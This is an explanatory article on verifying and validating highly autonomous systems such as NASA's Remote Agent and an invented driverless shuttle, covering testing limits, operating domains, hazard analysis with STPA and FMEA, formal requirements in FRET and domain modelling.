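# Verification and validation of highly autonomous systems in safety-critical operations

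## What has to be shown, and why ordinary testing falls short

Verification and validation (V&V) is the work of gathering evidence that a system will behave acceptably before people depend on it. Engineers summarize verification as checking that software "does things right" and validation as checking that it "does the right things" (Pecheur, 2000, *Verification and Validation of Autonomy Software at NASA*). More precisely, verification checks that the system meets its stated requirements, while validation checks that the system, and the requirements themselves, serve the intended purpose in real conditions.

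A driverless shuttle that carries passengers between a railway station and a hospital might have to stop within 10 metres from 20 km/h when its sensors report an obstacle. Engineers verify that the shuttle meets this requirement by measuring its stopping distances. They validate the requirement by finding out whether 10 metres is short enough on a street where children step out between parked cars. The shuttle could pass verification and still fail validation.

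NASA (2021) describes autonomy as a system's ability to reach goals without outside control, whereas automation needs preplanned instructions. A spacecraft is automated if it fires its engine at 14:05 because an engineer wrote that time into its command file, and autonomous if it receives a week's goals and works out its own commands. A highly autonomous system works this way for long periods without step-by-step human commands.

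An operation is safety-critical if a failure can kill or injure people or cause comparably serious damage. The shuttle's journey is a clear example. Operating an uncrewed spacecraft is a less obvious one, but Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* that a failure in orbit can degrade navigation and communication services or scatter collision debris, with effects that spread to other orbits.

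### Remote Agent: from a goal to a command

The best-documented early example of such a system is Remote Agent, software that plans and carries out a spacecraft's activities. NASA's Ames Research Center and its Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) developed it and tried it in 1999 on Deep Space 1, a probe launched on 24 October 1998 to test 12 new technologies. According to JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999), the software ran for 29 hours from 17 May and for six more on 21 May, while the team simulated four failures. Remote Agent controlled only part of the spacecraft, mainly the ion engine, the camera, the pointing and some power switches.

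*Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000) describes the Remote Agent's three main parts. A planner turns goals into a schedule of tasks. An executive breaks the tasks into commands and sends them. A diagnosis engine called Livingstone uses sensor readings to work out what state the hardware is in and suggests repairs. Each is a reasoning engine, general software that could serve another mission unchanged. The details specific to Deep Space 1 are in domain models, which are explicit, machine-readable descriptions of the spacecraft and its rules. The three engines use models with different levels of detail. The planner's model, for example, includes a rule that forbids taking pictures while the spacecraft is thrusting, and another that specifies that thrusting draws 2,416 watts and requires the spacecraft to hold a constant direction.

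One goal shows how the parts work together. The ground team stored an instruction to spend one hour a day on orbit determination, which establishes where the spacecraft is. Under the planner's model, this required pictures of certain asteroids that serve as beacons, so the planner queried the navigation software for suitable ones and scheduled a camera task for each. The camera also had to point at the asteroid during the exposure, so the planner added a turn if the spacecraft was facing elsewhere. The executive then took the finished plan, split each camera task into individual snapshots, and passed the commands one at a time to the ordinary flight software, checking throughout that the camera stayed on.

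Livingstone checked whether each command had its expected effect. For instance, after a command to power the camera, both the switch sensor and the current sensor should read "on". If they did not, Livingstone searched its model for the most likely fault and proposed a remedy, such as repeating the command or resetting a device. If no remedy worked, the executive dropped the plan, put the spacecraft into a standby state and requested a new plan that allowed for the broken part.

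Remote Agent generated its own command sequences, so engineers could not read them in advance as they would a conventional command file. They had to judge every plan the software might produce. Bernard and colleagues argued that this was not a break with the past, because conventional fault protection also acts on the spacecraft's current state without an operator, and engineers predict its behaviour within bounds and gain confidence in it by testing. Yet they conceded in the same report that no method existed for characterising what Remote Agent would do in novel situations, which made it hard to state bounds on its behaviour. Brat and Jonsson write in *Challenges in verification and validation of autonomous systems for space exploration* that flexibility is the strength of these systems but also their main weakness when it comes to validation.

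### Why nobody can test every case

Ordinary software testing works from scenarios. Engineers connect the program to a test harness, feed it a series of inputs and compare each output with the one they expected. Pecheur notes that this suits a conventional controller, which consists mostly of fixed sequences that an operator starts one by one, so engineers can test each sequence separately.

Suppose that 20 conditions in the shuttle and its surroundings, such as rain, low sun, a cyclist alongside, a dirty camera or a blocked lane, can each be present or absent independently of the others. That gives 2^20, or 1,048,576, combinations. A simulator that finished one case per second would need 12 days to run them all. The Remote Agent team managed ten tests in four weeks on one of the realistic test benches for Deep Space 1, and at that rate the same cases would take about 8,000 years. Ten more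 conditions would multiply the total by 1,024.

Testers don't need to try every combination, because many lead to the same behaviour. They can test a sample instead. A common method is to cover every pair of conditions in all four of its settings, on the assumption that most faults come from one or two conditions at a time. For 20 yes/no conditions, eight well-chosen tests are enough. But this method can miss faults that depend on three or more conditions. Remote Agent's planner had a weakness that depended on three quantities together: the time needed to start the engine, the time left before the next set of navigation pictures, and the length of the turn to the first asteroid. The automatically generated tests covered only pairs and missed it. To choose a good sample, testers need to know which conditions interact, which is much of what they hoped to learn from the tests.

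The million cases also leave out the history of events. If ten of the 20 conditions are events, they can occur in 3,628,800 different orders, and the right response to the tenth may depend on the previous nine. The system's own actions are part of this history. A shuttle that brakes early meets a different cyclist from the one it would have met at full speed, so a recording of an old journey cannot test it properly. Engineers need closed-loop tests, in which the system's actions change the situation it responds to next. Hobbs and colleagues observe that traditional spacecraft testing often uses recorded data and mainly establishes that the code works on the flight computer.

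Even testing every possible input can miss timing faults. When several parts of a program run at once, small differences in scheduling can produce different behaviour from identical inputs, so a test that passes once may fail when repeated. Remote Agent stalled in flight because of a timing fault that, according to JPL, had not appeared in about 3,000 runs on Earth. A duplicate computer would be little help against such a fault. Pecheur explains that hardware fails through wear or damage, which a spare can cover, but software fails almost entirely through design errors, which an identical copy shares.

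Testing assumes that the tester knows what the correct output would have been, but often nobody has written it down. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026), a workshop report by some thirty researchers, gives two examples of properties that are hard to define: "avoid collisions with pedestrians" and "be polite and let people pass when culturally appropriate". The second is plainly vague. The first is vague too, though less obviously, because it doesn't specify how much clearance a shuttle should give a person standing at the kerb, or whether it should brake hard enough to throw its own passengers forward. A test can therefore end with an action that is neither clearly right nor clearly wrong.

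Learned components, usually neural networks, also make it harder to draw conclusions from testing, because their behaviour comes from training and not from written rules that a reviewer can inspect. Hobbs and colleagues say that a trained network controller is typically fixed and gives the same output for the same input, and that many are small, with two to six internal layers. But it is hard to predict what a network will do with inputs that were not tested. A reviewer can work out from a written rule such as "brake below 10 metres" what should happen at 9 metres and at 3, but has no comparable rule for a network that brakes correctly in a thousand tests, so the network may behave unexpectedly in a situation unlike its training.

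Finally, realistic test equipment is scarce. The best test benches for Deep Space 1 were oversubscribed and difficult to configure, and they could run no faster than real time. Before a recent flight of a learned controller on a small satellite, Hobbs and colleagues ran thousands of simple simulations, but only ten tests with the flight processor and eight with additional spacecraft hardware. Project schedules also leave little time for more tests. NASA estimates that planning and carrying out V&V already takes about 80% of the time on a typical spacecraft project, compared with 20% for design.

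### The trust gap

Hobbs and colleagues call the main barrier to adoption a "trust gap", an idea they trace to a 2023 paper on readiness levels for space autonomy. Engineers haven't tested these systems enough for anyone to trust them, so mission owners don't grant the flights and bench time needed to gather the missing evidence.

This diagnosis is not based on measurement, but it agrees with Brat and Jonsson's report that mission managers believe in flying what has already flown successfully. Their caution is reasonable. NASA lost both spacecraft of its 1998 Mars Surveyor missions, which together cost over $300 million, although the systems on board were fairly simple. A manager who adds an unfamiliar planner to such a mission adds another way for it to fail, while much of the benefit from the experience goes to later missions.

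Teams that have narrowed the gap did so by asking for a little trust at a time. The Remote Agent team designed its experiment to start with a plan prepared on the ground and only later move to planning on board. For the later Mars Exploration Rovers, planning software called MAPGEN stayed on Earth, where it helped ground staff build each day's plan. Even so, Brat and Jonsson say, validation was a critical obstacle to its acceptance. Early trials of learned controllers in orbit have mostly involved pointing a satellite rather than moving it, probably because, as Hobbs and colleagues suggest, pointing is simpler to train and safer to test. The weakness of this approach is that confidence gained on an easy task does not automatically carry over to a hard one, so a good record in pointing a small satellite is weak evidence that a controller can dock with a crewed station.

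### What each kind of evidence can show

Since no amount of testing covers every case, engineers draw on several sorts of evidence with different blind spots.

| Kind of evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Proof (formal verification) | A stated property holds in every case that the model covers | Whether the model matches reality, and whether the property was the right one |
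| Simulation | Behaviour over thousands of varied cases, including some too dangerous to stage | Effects that nobody put into the simulator |
| Physical tests | The influence of real processors, sensors, motors and surroundings | Rare combinations, and conditions that the test site cannot reproduce |
| Operating record | How often failures occurred in actual use | Failures too rare for the hours so far, and behaviour after a change of software or place |
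| Runtime limits | A monitor can keep the system inside a stated boundary | Hazards that nobody can express as a boundary, and whether the system does its job |
| Human supervision | People can notice and correct particular failures in time | Failures that are too fast for people or invisible to them |

Proof is the only method that covers all cases, but Pecheur notes that it usually concerns an abstract model because the complete program is too large to handle. Proof is even more limited for neural networks. Hobbs and colleagues consider current methods impractical for complex spacecraft control because they work only for small problems over short periods.

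Simulation misleads when it overstates what the hardware can do. Farrell and colleagues review a project on a robotic arm for grabbing space debris, in which some requirements appeared to hold in simulation until trials on a physical testbed revealed the equipment's limits. Even a better testbed must itself be validated. Brat and Jonsson conclude that field tests are unavoidable, and add that even these only approximate conditions in a place like Mars.

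Managers find a system's operating record the most persuasive evidence, but early on it is also the thinnest evidence available. Remote Agent's entire flight record, for example, is 35 hours. Even a long record needs careful interpretation, because timing faults can go undetected for years in code that seems well proven, as Bernard and colleagues learned.

Runtime limits and human supervision can reduce the harm from a system's wrong action, but they don't make its choice of action any better. Engineers who rely on them must therefore show that the monitor or the human supervisor detects trouble early enough. Distance can make human supervision impossible. A signal takes up to 20 minutes to reach Mars, which is too long for a person on Earth to intervene as a lander touches down. Where supervision is feasible, trials with real operators can measure their workload and situational awareness,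 and test the handover of control.

Researchers have not settled how to combine results from different verification methods. Farrell and colleagues ask whether those results deserve different degrees of confidence, whether overall confidence can be quantified, and whether two methods applied to one system examined the same property. The most promising practice they describe is to use the results of each method to correct the others. In a study of a robot that hands table legs to a human partner, researchers combined proof, simulation and physical experiments. Whenever one method exposed a flaw in the models or requirements used for another, they revised them.

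Before it can prove or test anything, a team must state the operating domain, meaning the conditions in which the system may operate, along with the hazards there and the behaviour required. It also encodes domain knowledge early, because the model that drives a planner has to be checked too. Proof and simulation come before hardware tests, so that scarce bench time is not spent on faults that a desktop computer could have found. The team then checks the resulting estimates against experience in operation. Throughout this work, it has to develop the monitors, fallback controllers and duties of human supervisors, since these determine which failures are still dangerous. The team can then assemble a safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated operating domain, and submit it for approval. After release, any change to the software or the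 route can invalidate part of that argument and send the team back to an earlier step.

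## Defining operating conditions, hazards and requirements

### Writing an operating domain

Each condition in an operating domain, which car makers usually call an operational design domain, needs a limit that someone can check. For example, a domain could specify "up to 4 mm of rain per hour" instead of "light rain", which two people can interpret differently.

The shuttle that runs between the railway station and the hospital is an invented vehicle. Its top speed is 10 m/s (36 km/h), its sensors detect a person at up to 20 m, and it follows a fixed urban route. A team might write its operating domain like this, with figures chosen for illustration:

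| Condition | Limit | How the shuttle detects the limit | What it does next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | Within 0.5 m of the mapped path | Compares its satellite position with landmarks on the map | Stops and alerts the control room |
| Speed | 10 m/s, or 5.5 m/s beside the parked cars near the hospital | Wheel sensors | Brakes to the limit |
| Visibility | Sensors detect a person at 20 m | Measures how far away they pick up marker posts along the route | Slows down, and parks at the next stop if the range keeps shrinking |
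| Rain | Up to 4 mm per hour | Rain sensor on the roof | Parks at the next stop |
| Ice | None on the road | Air temperature below 3 °C | Stays where it is parked, or crawls to the next stop |
| Equipment | Both brake circuits and every sensor working | Self-test once a second | Stops at once for a brake fault, otherwise parks at the next stop |

The visibility limit is based on whether the sensors can still detect a person at 20 m. It omits fog, darkness and dirt because the cause matters less. The marker posts let the shuttle measure visibility on every trip. Ice is harder to measure because the shuttle has no ice sensor, so the team uses air temperature as a substitute. This keeps the shuttle parked on many dry, cold days and still fails to detect ice in shaded patches that stay frozen after the air has warmed.

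A vehicle can also infer a condition from its own behaviour. NASA's *Autonomous Systems Taxonomy* (2018) defines anomaly detection as determining that the environment or the system lacks its expected characteristics, and one of its examples is a rover that sinks too far into loose sand. The shuttle could compare how quickly it slows with how hard it is braking. A mismatch would mean a slippery road or a faulty brake, and either is a reason to stop. But the shuttle could detect the mismatch only after it had started to brake, possibly to avoid hitting a person.

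Conditions that are each within their limits can be dangerous in combination. The operating domain allows rain at 3 mm per hour and a speed of 10 m/s, but the shuttle needs more room to stop on a wet road. The team should either lower the speed limit in rain or show that the shuttle can stop safely from 10 m/s in those conditions.

### Leaving the domain

Engineers have to give the system's response to reaching a limit as much thought as the limit itself, and analyse that response for hazards. The shuttle can stop almost anywhere, but someone could die if it blocked the hospital's ambulance entrance, so the team has to mark that stretch as one to clear before stopping. A drone has fewer options. The workshop report by Farrell and colleagues describes a project on drones that inspect underground mines, where there is no satellite positioning and the radio signal may fail. If the signal fails,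 the drone retraces its path and lands. It can still hit a wall or mine equipment on the way back, and in the worst case cause a fire or an explosion.

When NASA landed two rovers on Mars in 2004, wind could push a lander sideways faster than its airbags could withstand. Software called DIMES photographed the ground during the descent, measured how far a feature had moved between pictures, and calculated the sideways velocity so that rockets could compensate. *Case Studies in Verifying Spacecraft Autonomy*, by Prokop, Dorney and colleagues, lists the requirements for DIMES. Because a lander cannot pause or abort its descent, the software had to finish within 20 seconds. It also had to have less than a 0.1% chance of reporting a wrong velocity and at most a 10% chance of reporting none. The limit on wrong answers was a hundred times stricter because a wrong velocity could wreck a landing that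 would otherwise have succeeded. The engineers therefore designed DIMES to recognise when its estimate was unreliable and gave it four chances to produce a good one.

An unnecessary response also does harm. A patient shuttle that parks whenever it rains is safe for pedestrians, but its passengers will miss their appointments. Prokop and colleagues explain that engineers for NASA's Space Launch System rocket estimated how many crew losses each automatic abort would prevent and weighed this against the risk that it would trigger needlessly and end the mission.

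### Looking for hazards

A hazard is a system state that will lead to an accident if the surrounding conditions are bad enough. Engineers have many methods for finding hazards, including two that work in opposite directions.

In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts divide the system into components, write down what each one does, and list the ways it could fail, with the causes and effects. They then score each failure to decide which to deal with first. *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) applies FMEA to a car's forward collision avoidance system and scores severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection from 1 to 5. A software defect that stopped the manual brake from taking over scored 5 × 4 × 4 = 80 out of a possible 125. An attacker impersonating a measuring device was equally severe but scored only 5 × 1 × 3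 = 15, and the team warned that multiplying the scores can mislead in such cases. The list of failures can also become very long, as it did for engineers on the Space Launch System, who had more than 30,000 failure modes to consider.

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which the safety engineer Nancy Leveson has developed since 2004, starts with the accidents people want to avoid. Analysts draw the system as control loops, in which a controller sends commands and receives feedback, and look for commands that could be unsafe in some situation. According to *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015), this includes scenarios in which nothing fails and the danger comes from how parts interact.

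For the shuttle, one loss to avoid is the death or injury of a person in the street. A hazard that leads to it is that the shuttle moves towards someone who is too close for it to stop. The control loop runs from the driving software to the brakes, which slow the vehicle, and back through the sensors, which report the speed and any objects ahead. The software uses these reports to keep a list of objects in its path. STPA has four categories of unsafe command, and the brake command can fall into any of them:

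| How a command can be unsafe | The shuttle's brake command |
|---|---|
| Missing | The software does not brake for a person in the path |
| Wrong for the situation | It brakes hard on a clear road and throws standing passengers to the floor |
| Too early, too late or out of order | It brakes when the person is already too close |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | It releases the brakes while the person is still in front |

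The analysts also look at how the software could release the brakes too soon. In one scenario, a child drops a ball in front of the stopped shuttle and crouches to pick it up, below the roof sensor's field of view. The reports of the child stop, and after a second without them the software deletes the child from its list and drives off.

The analysts turn this cause into a requirement: after braking for a person, the shuttle shall keep its brakes on until its sensors confirm that the whole area in front of it is empty. The roof sensor cannot confirm this, so the shuttle also needs a sensor at bumper height.

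An FMEA might not have uncovered this case. Its entry for the roof sensor would probably list a dead sensor and a false reading, but here the sensor works and reads correctly. A good analyst could still find the problem under the software's entry, since software FMEA covers incorrect behaviour as well as breakdowns.

### Hazards with no broken part

ISO 21448, a 2022 international standard on the "safety of the intended functionality" of road vehicles, covers hazards like the crouching child. These hazards remain when everything works as designed, because either the specification has a gap or the technology has limits. For example, the designers might not have decided what the shuttle should do about a person lying in the road, or a camera might be unable to pick out a grey coat against a grey wall. The standard also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as a passenger leaning a bicycle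 against the front sensor. An older standard, ISO 26262, covers hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems.

These weaknesses cause harm only in certain circumstances, which the standard calls triggering conditions, such as low sun for a camera. Once engineers know a triggering condition, they can improve the sensor or narrow the operating domain, for instance by keeping the shuttle parked for the half hour when the sun shines straight down the station road. Conditions that nobody has thought of are harder to address, so ISO 21448 separates known from unknown hazardous scenarios and expects developers to search for the unknown ones through both testing and analysis.

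Spacecraft have hazards of this kind too. The AEGIS software lets Mars rovers autonomously select interesting rocks and point an instrument at them. On the Curiosity rover, that instrument is a laser. The hazards Prokop and colleagues list include pointing the camera at the sun and firing the laser at the rover. Either could happen without a component failing. AEGIS therefore runs its own safety checks rather than relying on the rover to do so, and its developers tested it with unusual inputs, such as images without rocks.

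### Which method finds more

Sulaman and colleagues compared STPA and FMEA on one collision avoidance system. One researcher had already analysed the system with STPA. A second then analysed it with FMEA from the same documents, without looking at the STPA results. STPA produced 22 hazards and FMEA 21, in roughly the same time. The published diagram shows 13 hazards in common, nine from STPA alone and eight from FMEA alone. But the detailed list gives 11 from STPA alone, because two of the shared STPA hazards each correspond to two FMEA entries.

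The list contains 30 different hazards. STPA found 22 and FMEA found 19, with 11 in common, so FMEA found half of STPA's hazards. If it also found half of all hazards, the total would be 38, and both analysts would have missed eight. This is a rough estimate, and the true number is probably higher because a hazard that is obvious to one analyst tends to be obvious to the other.

STPA and FMEA differed less in the kinds of hazard they found than STPA's supporters might expect. FMEA found many software hazards, and neither method found any involving human error, perhaps because the system needs little from the driver. STPA gave more detailed causes, especially for communication faults between components. But only one analyst applied each method, so the effect of the method cannot be separated from that of the analyst.

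Abdulkhaleq and Wagner used more people, dividing 21 students into three groups of seven. Each group applied STPA, FMEA and fault tree analysis, which works backwards from an accident to the combinations of events that could cause it. The groups used a different system for each method: a train door controller, anti-lock brakes or an aircraft collision warning system. The researchers counted the software safety requirements each group wrote, which are not the same as hazards.

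| Method | Mean share of requirements | Mean share of requirement types | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 0.443 | 0.70 | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 0.326 | 0.60 | 94 minutes |
| Fault trees | 0.231 | 0.30 | 88 minutes |

The differences in the number of requirements and in time were statistically significant. However, the three figures in the first column add up to exactly 1, which suggests that they are each method's share of all the requirements the groups wrote, not the proportion of necessary requirements it found. STPA's lead over FMEA falls from 36% to about 10% when measured per minute of work, although the STPA groups may have run out of time in the two-hour sessions. The students were mostly new to all three methods, so experienced analysts might get different results.

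Other comparisons also favour STPA. One STPA analysis of a new air traffic procedure yielded 19 safety requirements that were missing from the official documents. But Sulaman and colleagues point out that people involved in developing STPA carried out the earlier comparisons with methods such as FMEA. *A comparison of hazard analysis methods capability for safety requirements generation* also recommends STPA over functional hazard analysis. The evidence justifies using STPA on a system like the shuttle, but not dropping FMEA, which found eight hazards that STPA missed.

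### From a vague sentence to a formula

Hazard analysis often produces requirements such as "The shuttle shall brake promptly for people." Nobody can test this without knowing what "promptly" means and which people count. A testable version gives a condition, a response and a time limit: "When the sensors report a person in the shuttle's path, the software shall command braking within 0.5 seconds." At top speed the shuttle travels 5 m in that time, which leaves 15 m of its detection range for braking. Whether that is enough depends on the brakes, and the calculation comes later, with the design of the monitors.

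NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET) helps engineers with the next step. They write each requirement in a restricted form of English called FRETISH, and FRET translates it into temporal logic, a notation for statements about what must be true at which times. Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2025), in *Adventures in FRET and Specification*, describe its five fields: the scope (the mode in which the requirement applies), the condition, the component, the timing and the response. Only the component and the response are compulsory, along with the word "shall". If the shuttle's software runs in steps, or ticks, of 0.1 seconds, its requirement becomes:

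`Upon person_in_path Shuttle shall within 5 ticks satisfy brake_commanded`

With the two variables shortened to *person* and *brake*, the formula is:

`(G ((¬person ∧ X person) → X F[0,5] brake)) ∧ (person → F[0,5] brake)`

Here G means "at every step", X means "at the next step", and F[0,5] means "now or within the next five steps". The symbols ¬, ∧ and → stand for "not", "and" and "if … then". The first half covers a person who appears while the shuttle is running. If nobody is in the path at one step and somebody is at the next, the shuttle must brake within five steps. The second half covers a person who is already in the path when the software starts.

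Engineers can now try to prove that a model of the software obeys the formula. They can also use it to check the real software as it runs, and *Monitoring ROS2* (2022) describes how FRET's output feeds a tool that generates such monitors. But the precise version also exposes a weakness that was easy to miss in the English sentence. Software that brakes for a single step and then lets go satisfies the formula. To rule this out, the team needs the requirement that came from the crouching child:

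`Upon brake_commanded Shuttle shall until path_confirmed_clear satisfy brake_commanded`

This translation takes considerable work in real projects. For an aircraft engine controller, Farrell and colleagues began with 14 requirements from an industrial partner and ended with 42, after discussions with experts and a study of 20 test cases. In *Plenty to FRET About*, Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues (2026) started with 146 requirements for a robot that helps people to dress, all derived from a hazard analysis. They split requirements that contained several duties and removed duplicates, which left 117 distinct FRETISH requirements. The work took ten weeks, including about ten hours of discussion with an expert on the dressing task.

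Much of that discussion was about words such as "timely". One requirement said that the robot should take corrective action "in a timely manner", which the team changed to "within 30 seconds". The figures came from the expert's experience of laboratory trials. FRET can express such a figure precisely, but validation is needed to determine whether 30 seconds is soon enough for someone whose arm is stuck in a sleeve.

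### How specifications go wrong

A missing condition can be hard to notice because the sentence still reads well. The engine controller had a normal mode and a stall-prevention mode, but the original requirements did not explain when it should switch between them. As a result, 38 of the 42 formal requirements specified no mode. Leaving out the time limit is just as risky, because FRET then allows the response to come at any later time, so a shuttle that brakes only after hitting someone would meet the requirement. An omission can also carry over into the domain model if engineers build it from the same documents.

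Requirements can also contradict each other. Suppose the shuttle must clear the ambulance entrance within ten seconds and must keep its brakes on until the path is clear. Each rule is sensible, but if a person stays in front of the shuttle at the entrance, no software can obey both. FRET can search for such conflicts with a realisability check, which tests whether any implementation could satisfy all the requirements.

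Chakraborty and colleagues found conflicting requirements for the dressing robot. One required the robot to confirm a command immediately if the situation was ambiguous or risky. Two others required it to use several input channels, not just speech, before confirming a command that was incomplete or hard to hear over background noise. In a noisy room with an ambiguous command, the robot would have to confirm at once and also wait. The team proposed new wording and repeated the check, but did not report the result. The check also showed that four of the six categories of requirement did not properly specify the robot's initial state.

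Such a check could miss conflicts even if it reported none. The team checked each category separately, so a conflict between a safety requirement and a communication requirement, for example, could go unnoticed. Some checks timed out, and FRET ignores probabilities when checking for conflicts.

The remaining problem is conditions that the sensors cannot observe. The shuttle's braking requirement depends on `person_in_path`, which is true when the sensors report a person, whether or not one is there. The shuttle can therefore meet the requirement and still run over someone the sensors missed. The dressing robot has a separate requirement to detect a potential collision with a probability of at least 0.9. This makes the assumption about detection explicit, but it would allow the robot to miss up to one potential collision in ten.

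*A Review of Verification and Validation for Space Autonomous Systems* (Cardoso, Kourtis and colleagues, 2021) describes a problem with Robonaut2, a humanoid robot on the International Space Station. A fault in its joint sensors produced readings that looked the same as those from high torque. The control system froze for safety and waited for instructions from Houston, although engineers had formally verified the robot. A rule that treats a sensor fault and high torque differently is useless if the robot cannot tell them apart. For every condition in a requirement, developers need to identify a measurement that reveals it. If there is none, they have to add a sensor or narrow the operating domain so that the condition cannot arise.

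## Encoding domain knowledge early: effects on schedule and cost

Requirements describe what a system must do, but software cannot plan from them alone. To photograph an asteroid, a planner also needs facts about the camera, such as which switch powers it, how long it takes to warm up and what the sensors read if the switch jams. On a conventional mission, engineers can keep such facts in handbooks and apply them when they write command sequences. Remote Agent's engines could not produce any plan or diagnosis until someone had encoded these facts in a domain model.

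Encoding domain knowledge early moves work towards the start of a project. Supporters expect later savings to make up for this work, because a late change should mean editing one entry in a model instead of rewriting code in several places. The evidence is mixed, and the savings depend heavily on how much retesting each edit requires.

### A model of a camera and its switch

Even a model of one camera and its power switch draws on the knowledge of several people:

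| What the model contains | Example | Who probably knows it |
|---|---|---|
| Components and connections | The switch connects the power supply to the camera. One sensor reports the switch's position and another reports the current | Electrical engineers |
| Modes | The camera is off, warming up, ready or taking a picture | The camera's designers |
| Constraints | The camera must point at its target for the whole exposure | Camera and attitude-control engineers |
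| Flight rules | No pictures while the engine is thrusting | Mission operators |
| Faults | The switch sticks on or off, or a sensor misreads | Reliability engineers, often from an FMEA |

Conventional projects write flight rules too, but Bernard and colleagues point out that engineers can at best use them to check a command sequence after someone has written it. A planner uses the same rules to generate the sequence.

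Here is an invented model, much simpler than Remote Agent's:

```
Switch: on, off, stuck on, stuck off, unknown
    on or stuck on        camera has power
    off or stuck off      camera has no power
    command "turn on"     off becomes on
    command "turn off"    on becomes off

Position sensor and current sensor: working, faulty
    working               reading is true
    faulty                reading could be anything

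Camera: off, warming up (5 min), ready, taking picture (10 min)
    all except off        need power
    taking picture        only straight after ready
                          only while pointing at the target
                          never while thrusting
```

Suppose the goal is a picture from 10:00 to 10:10. The camera must be ready at 10:00, so it has to start warming up by 9:55, and its switch must be on by then. The spacecraft must also point at the asteroid by 10:00. If the turn takes 20 minutes, it has to begin by 9:40, and the engine must stop by then because thrusting requires a constant direction. The planner derives all these times from the model. If the turn actually takes an hour, the engine must stop by 9:00, and a plan that allowed only 20 minutes will fail.

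The same model supports diagnosis. Suppose a switch has a 1 in 1,000 chance of sticking when it receives a command, each sensor has a 1 in 500 chance of being faulty, and these faults are independent. The software sends "turn off", but both sensors still report that the camera is on. A stuck switch would explain both readings and has a probability of 0.001. Two faulty sensors would also explain them, but the probability of that is 0.002 × 0.002, or 0.000004. The stuck switch is 250 times as likely, so the software should repeat the command.

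Suppose the position sensor reads "on" but the current has dropped to zero. A faulty position sensor would explain this, and the probability of that fault is 0.002. A stuck switch would explain it only if the current sensor had also failed, and the probability of both failures is 0.000002. The switch has therefore almost certainly worked and does not need repair. Nobody had to write a separate rule for either situation.

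Without the current sensor, the two situations would look identical. The software would attribute the fault to the position sensor, which fails more often than the switch, and could leave the camera running. Engineers can discover this from the model before anyone builds the hardware, when adding a sensor is still cheap.

The model omits the reason a switch sticks. The remedy is the same whether the contacts have welded together or the driver circuit has failed, so Bernard and colleagues recommend modelling only the differences that call for different responses. The "unknown" mode covers any behaviour that fits none of the other modes, which lets the software conclude that a component has failed even if nobody foresaw how.

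Engineers can also reuse a description within a model. Remote Agent's diagnosis model contained 12 switches, all based on one description with seven modes. But the savings are smaller for a one-off device. The planner's model of the Deep Space 1 camera had seven possible states or activities and 14 sets of constraints, and most of these would be of little use for anything but a camera.

### Who should write the model, and when

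The Remote Agent team divided the work by engine. One group modelled the whole spacecraft for the planner, another for the executive and a third for the diagnosis engine. This made sense for a first attempt, because each group understood its own software. But it scattered the knowledge of each subsystem, so anyone who wanted to know how Remote Agent controlled the camera had to ask three people. The division also made it easier for different parts of a model to rest on conflicting, unwritten assumptions.

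Bernard and colleagues recommend organising future teams by subsystem, so that one group writes all the attitude control models, for example. They also want spacecraft experts to write the models themselves, using simpler languages and familiar tools, instead of explaining their subject to AI specialists. Even specifying goals for the experiment was a "black art" that only one or two team members had mastered.

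*Infusion of autonomy technology into space missions* (Aljabri, Bernard and colleagues, 1998) supports part of this advice. It concludes that staff from outside the autonomy team must take an active part in development, and that differences in terminology made new concepts hard to communicate.

Some knowledge spans several subsystems. On Deep Space 1, the separate mechanisms that rotated the engine and the solar panels communicated with the main computer through the same electronics board. Restarting the board could cure a fault in the engine's mechanism, but it also interrupted control of the solar panels. An engine expert might write a sensible recovery procedure without ever learning about its effect on the panels. Bernard and colleagues therefore want systems engineers to handle constraints that cross subsystem boundaries, including power sharing.

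This arrangement is a recommendation based on experience, and the Remote Agent team did not try it. One risk is that a camera expert can write a correct rule that makes planning too slow. A planner searches through possible plans and needs hints from engineers, called heuristics, about which to try first. Adapting Remote Agent's planner to a new mission would involve collecting and encoding the flight rules, and designing heuristics that let it find a valid plan in the time available. Designing the heuristics requires someone who understands the search.

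How early knowledge can be encoded depends on the kind of knowledge. Engineers know early that a camera needs power and has to point at its target, but they may not know how long a turn takes until they have tested the attitude-control software. A sensible early model therefore fixes the structure and gives uncertain quantities a wide range. Bernard and colleagues suggest building and testing the model in small steps instead of completing it before any testing.

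Autonomy also brings some deadlines forward. On a conventional mission, ground staff can continue to refine their procedures after launch. Aljabri and colleagues warn that software models for jobs traditionally done on the ground must be ready early enough to go on board. They also advise planning for late features so that a shortfall does not threaten the launch date. Deep Space 1 similarly had to scale back after 16 months of development, reducing Remote Agent from full-time control of the spacecraft to a separate experiment.

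### What Remote Agent's records show

Bernard and colleagues put the total cost of Remote Agent at $8 million, in three phases:

| Phase | Dates | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype to see whether AI methods could operate a spacecraft | May to November 1995 | $0.5 million |
| Development as part of the main flight software | December 1995 to March 1997 | $4.5 million |
| Development, testing and flight as an experiment | April 1997 to June 1999 | $3 million |

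The team had thus spent $5 million before work on the reduced experiment began. These figures combine the engines, models, integration and testing, so the cost of the modelling can't be determined from them. There is also no comparable figure for a conventional system that did the same job.

NASA found it easier to reuse the ideas behind the planner and the diagnosis engine than to reuse their code. It soon redesigned both and rewrote them in C++, because the originals were in Lisp, which had been difficult to adapt to the flight computer. Reusing the code would, in principle, have let a second mission pay only for new models.

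The best evidence for early encoding is that the models changed little. The team built the initial models before April 1997, and Bernard and colleagues report that the executive and diagnosis models did not change for the next year and a half. The planner's model changed only to make the search more efficient, not because the team had learned anything new about the spacecraft. Bernard and colleagues conclude that abstract models need little tuning and that teams can write them before the hardware details are settled.

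This conclusion needs qualifying, partly because the same report says that problems found in development and testing led to several extensions and redesigns of the models and engines. It also says that the executive's models were still changing between February and April 1999, when the team finally received details of how the flight software worked. These late changes were mostly local and did not affect the planner's model.

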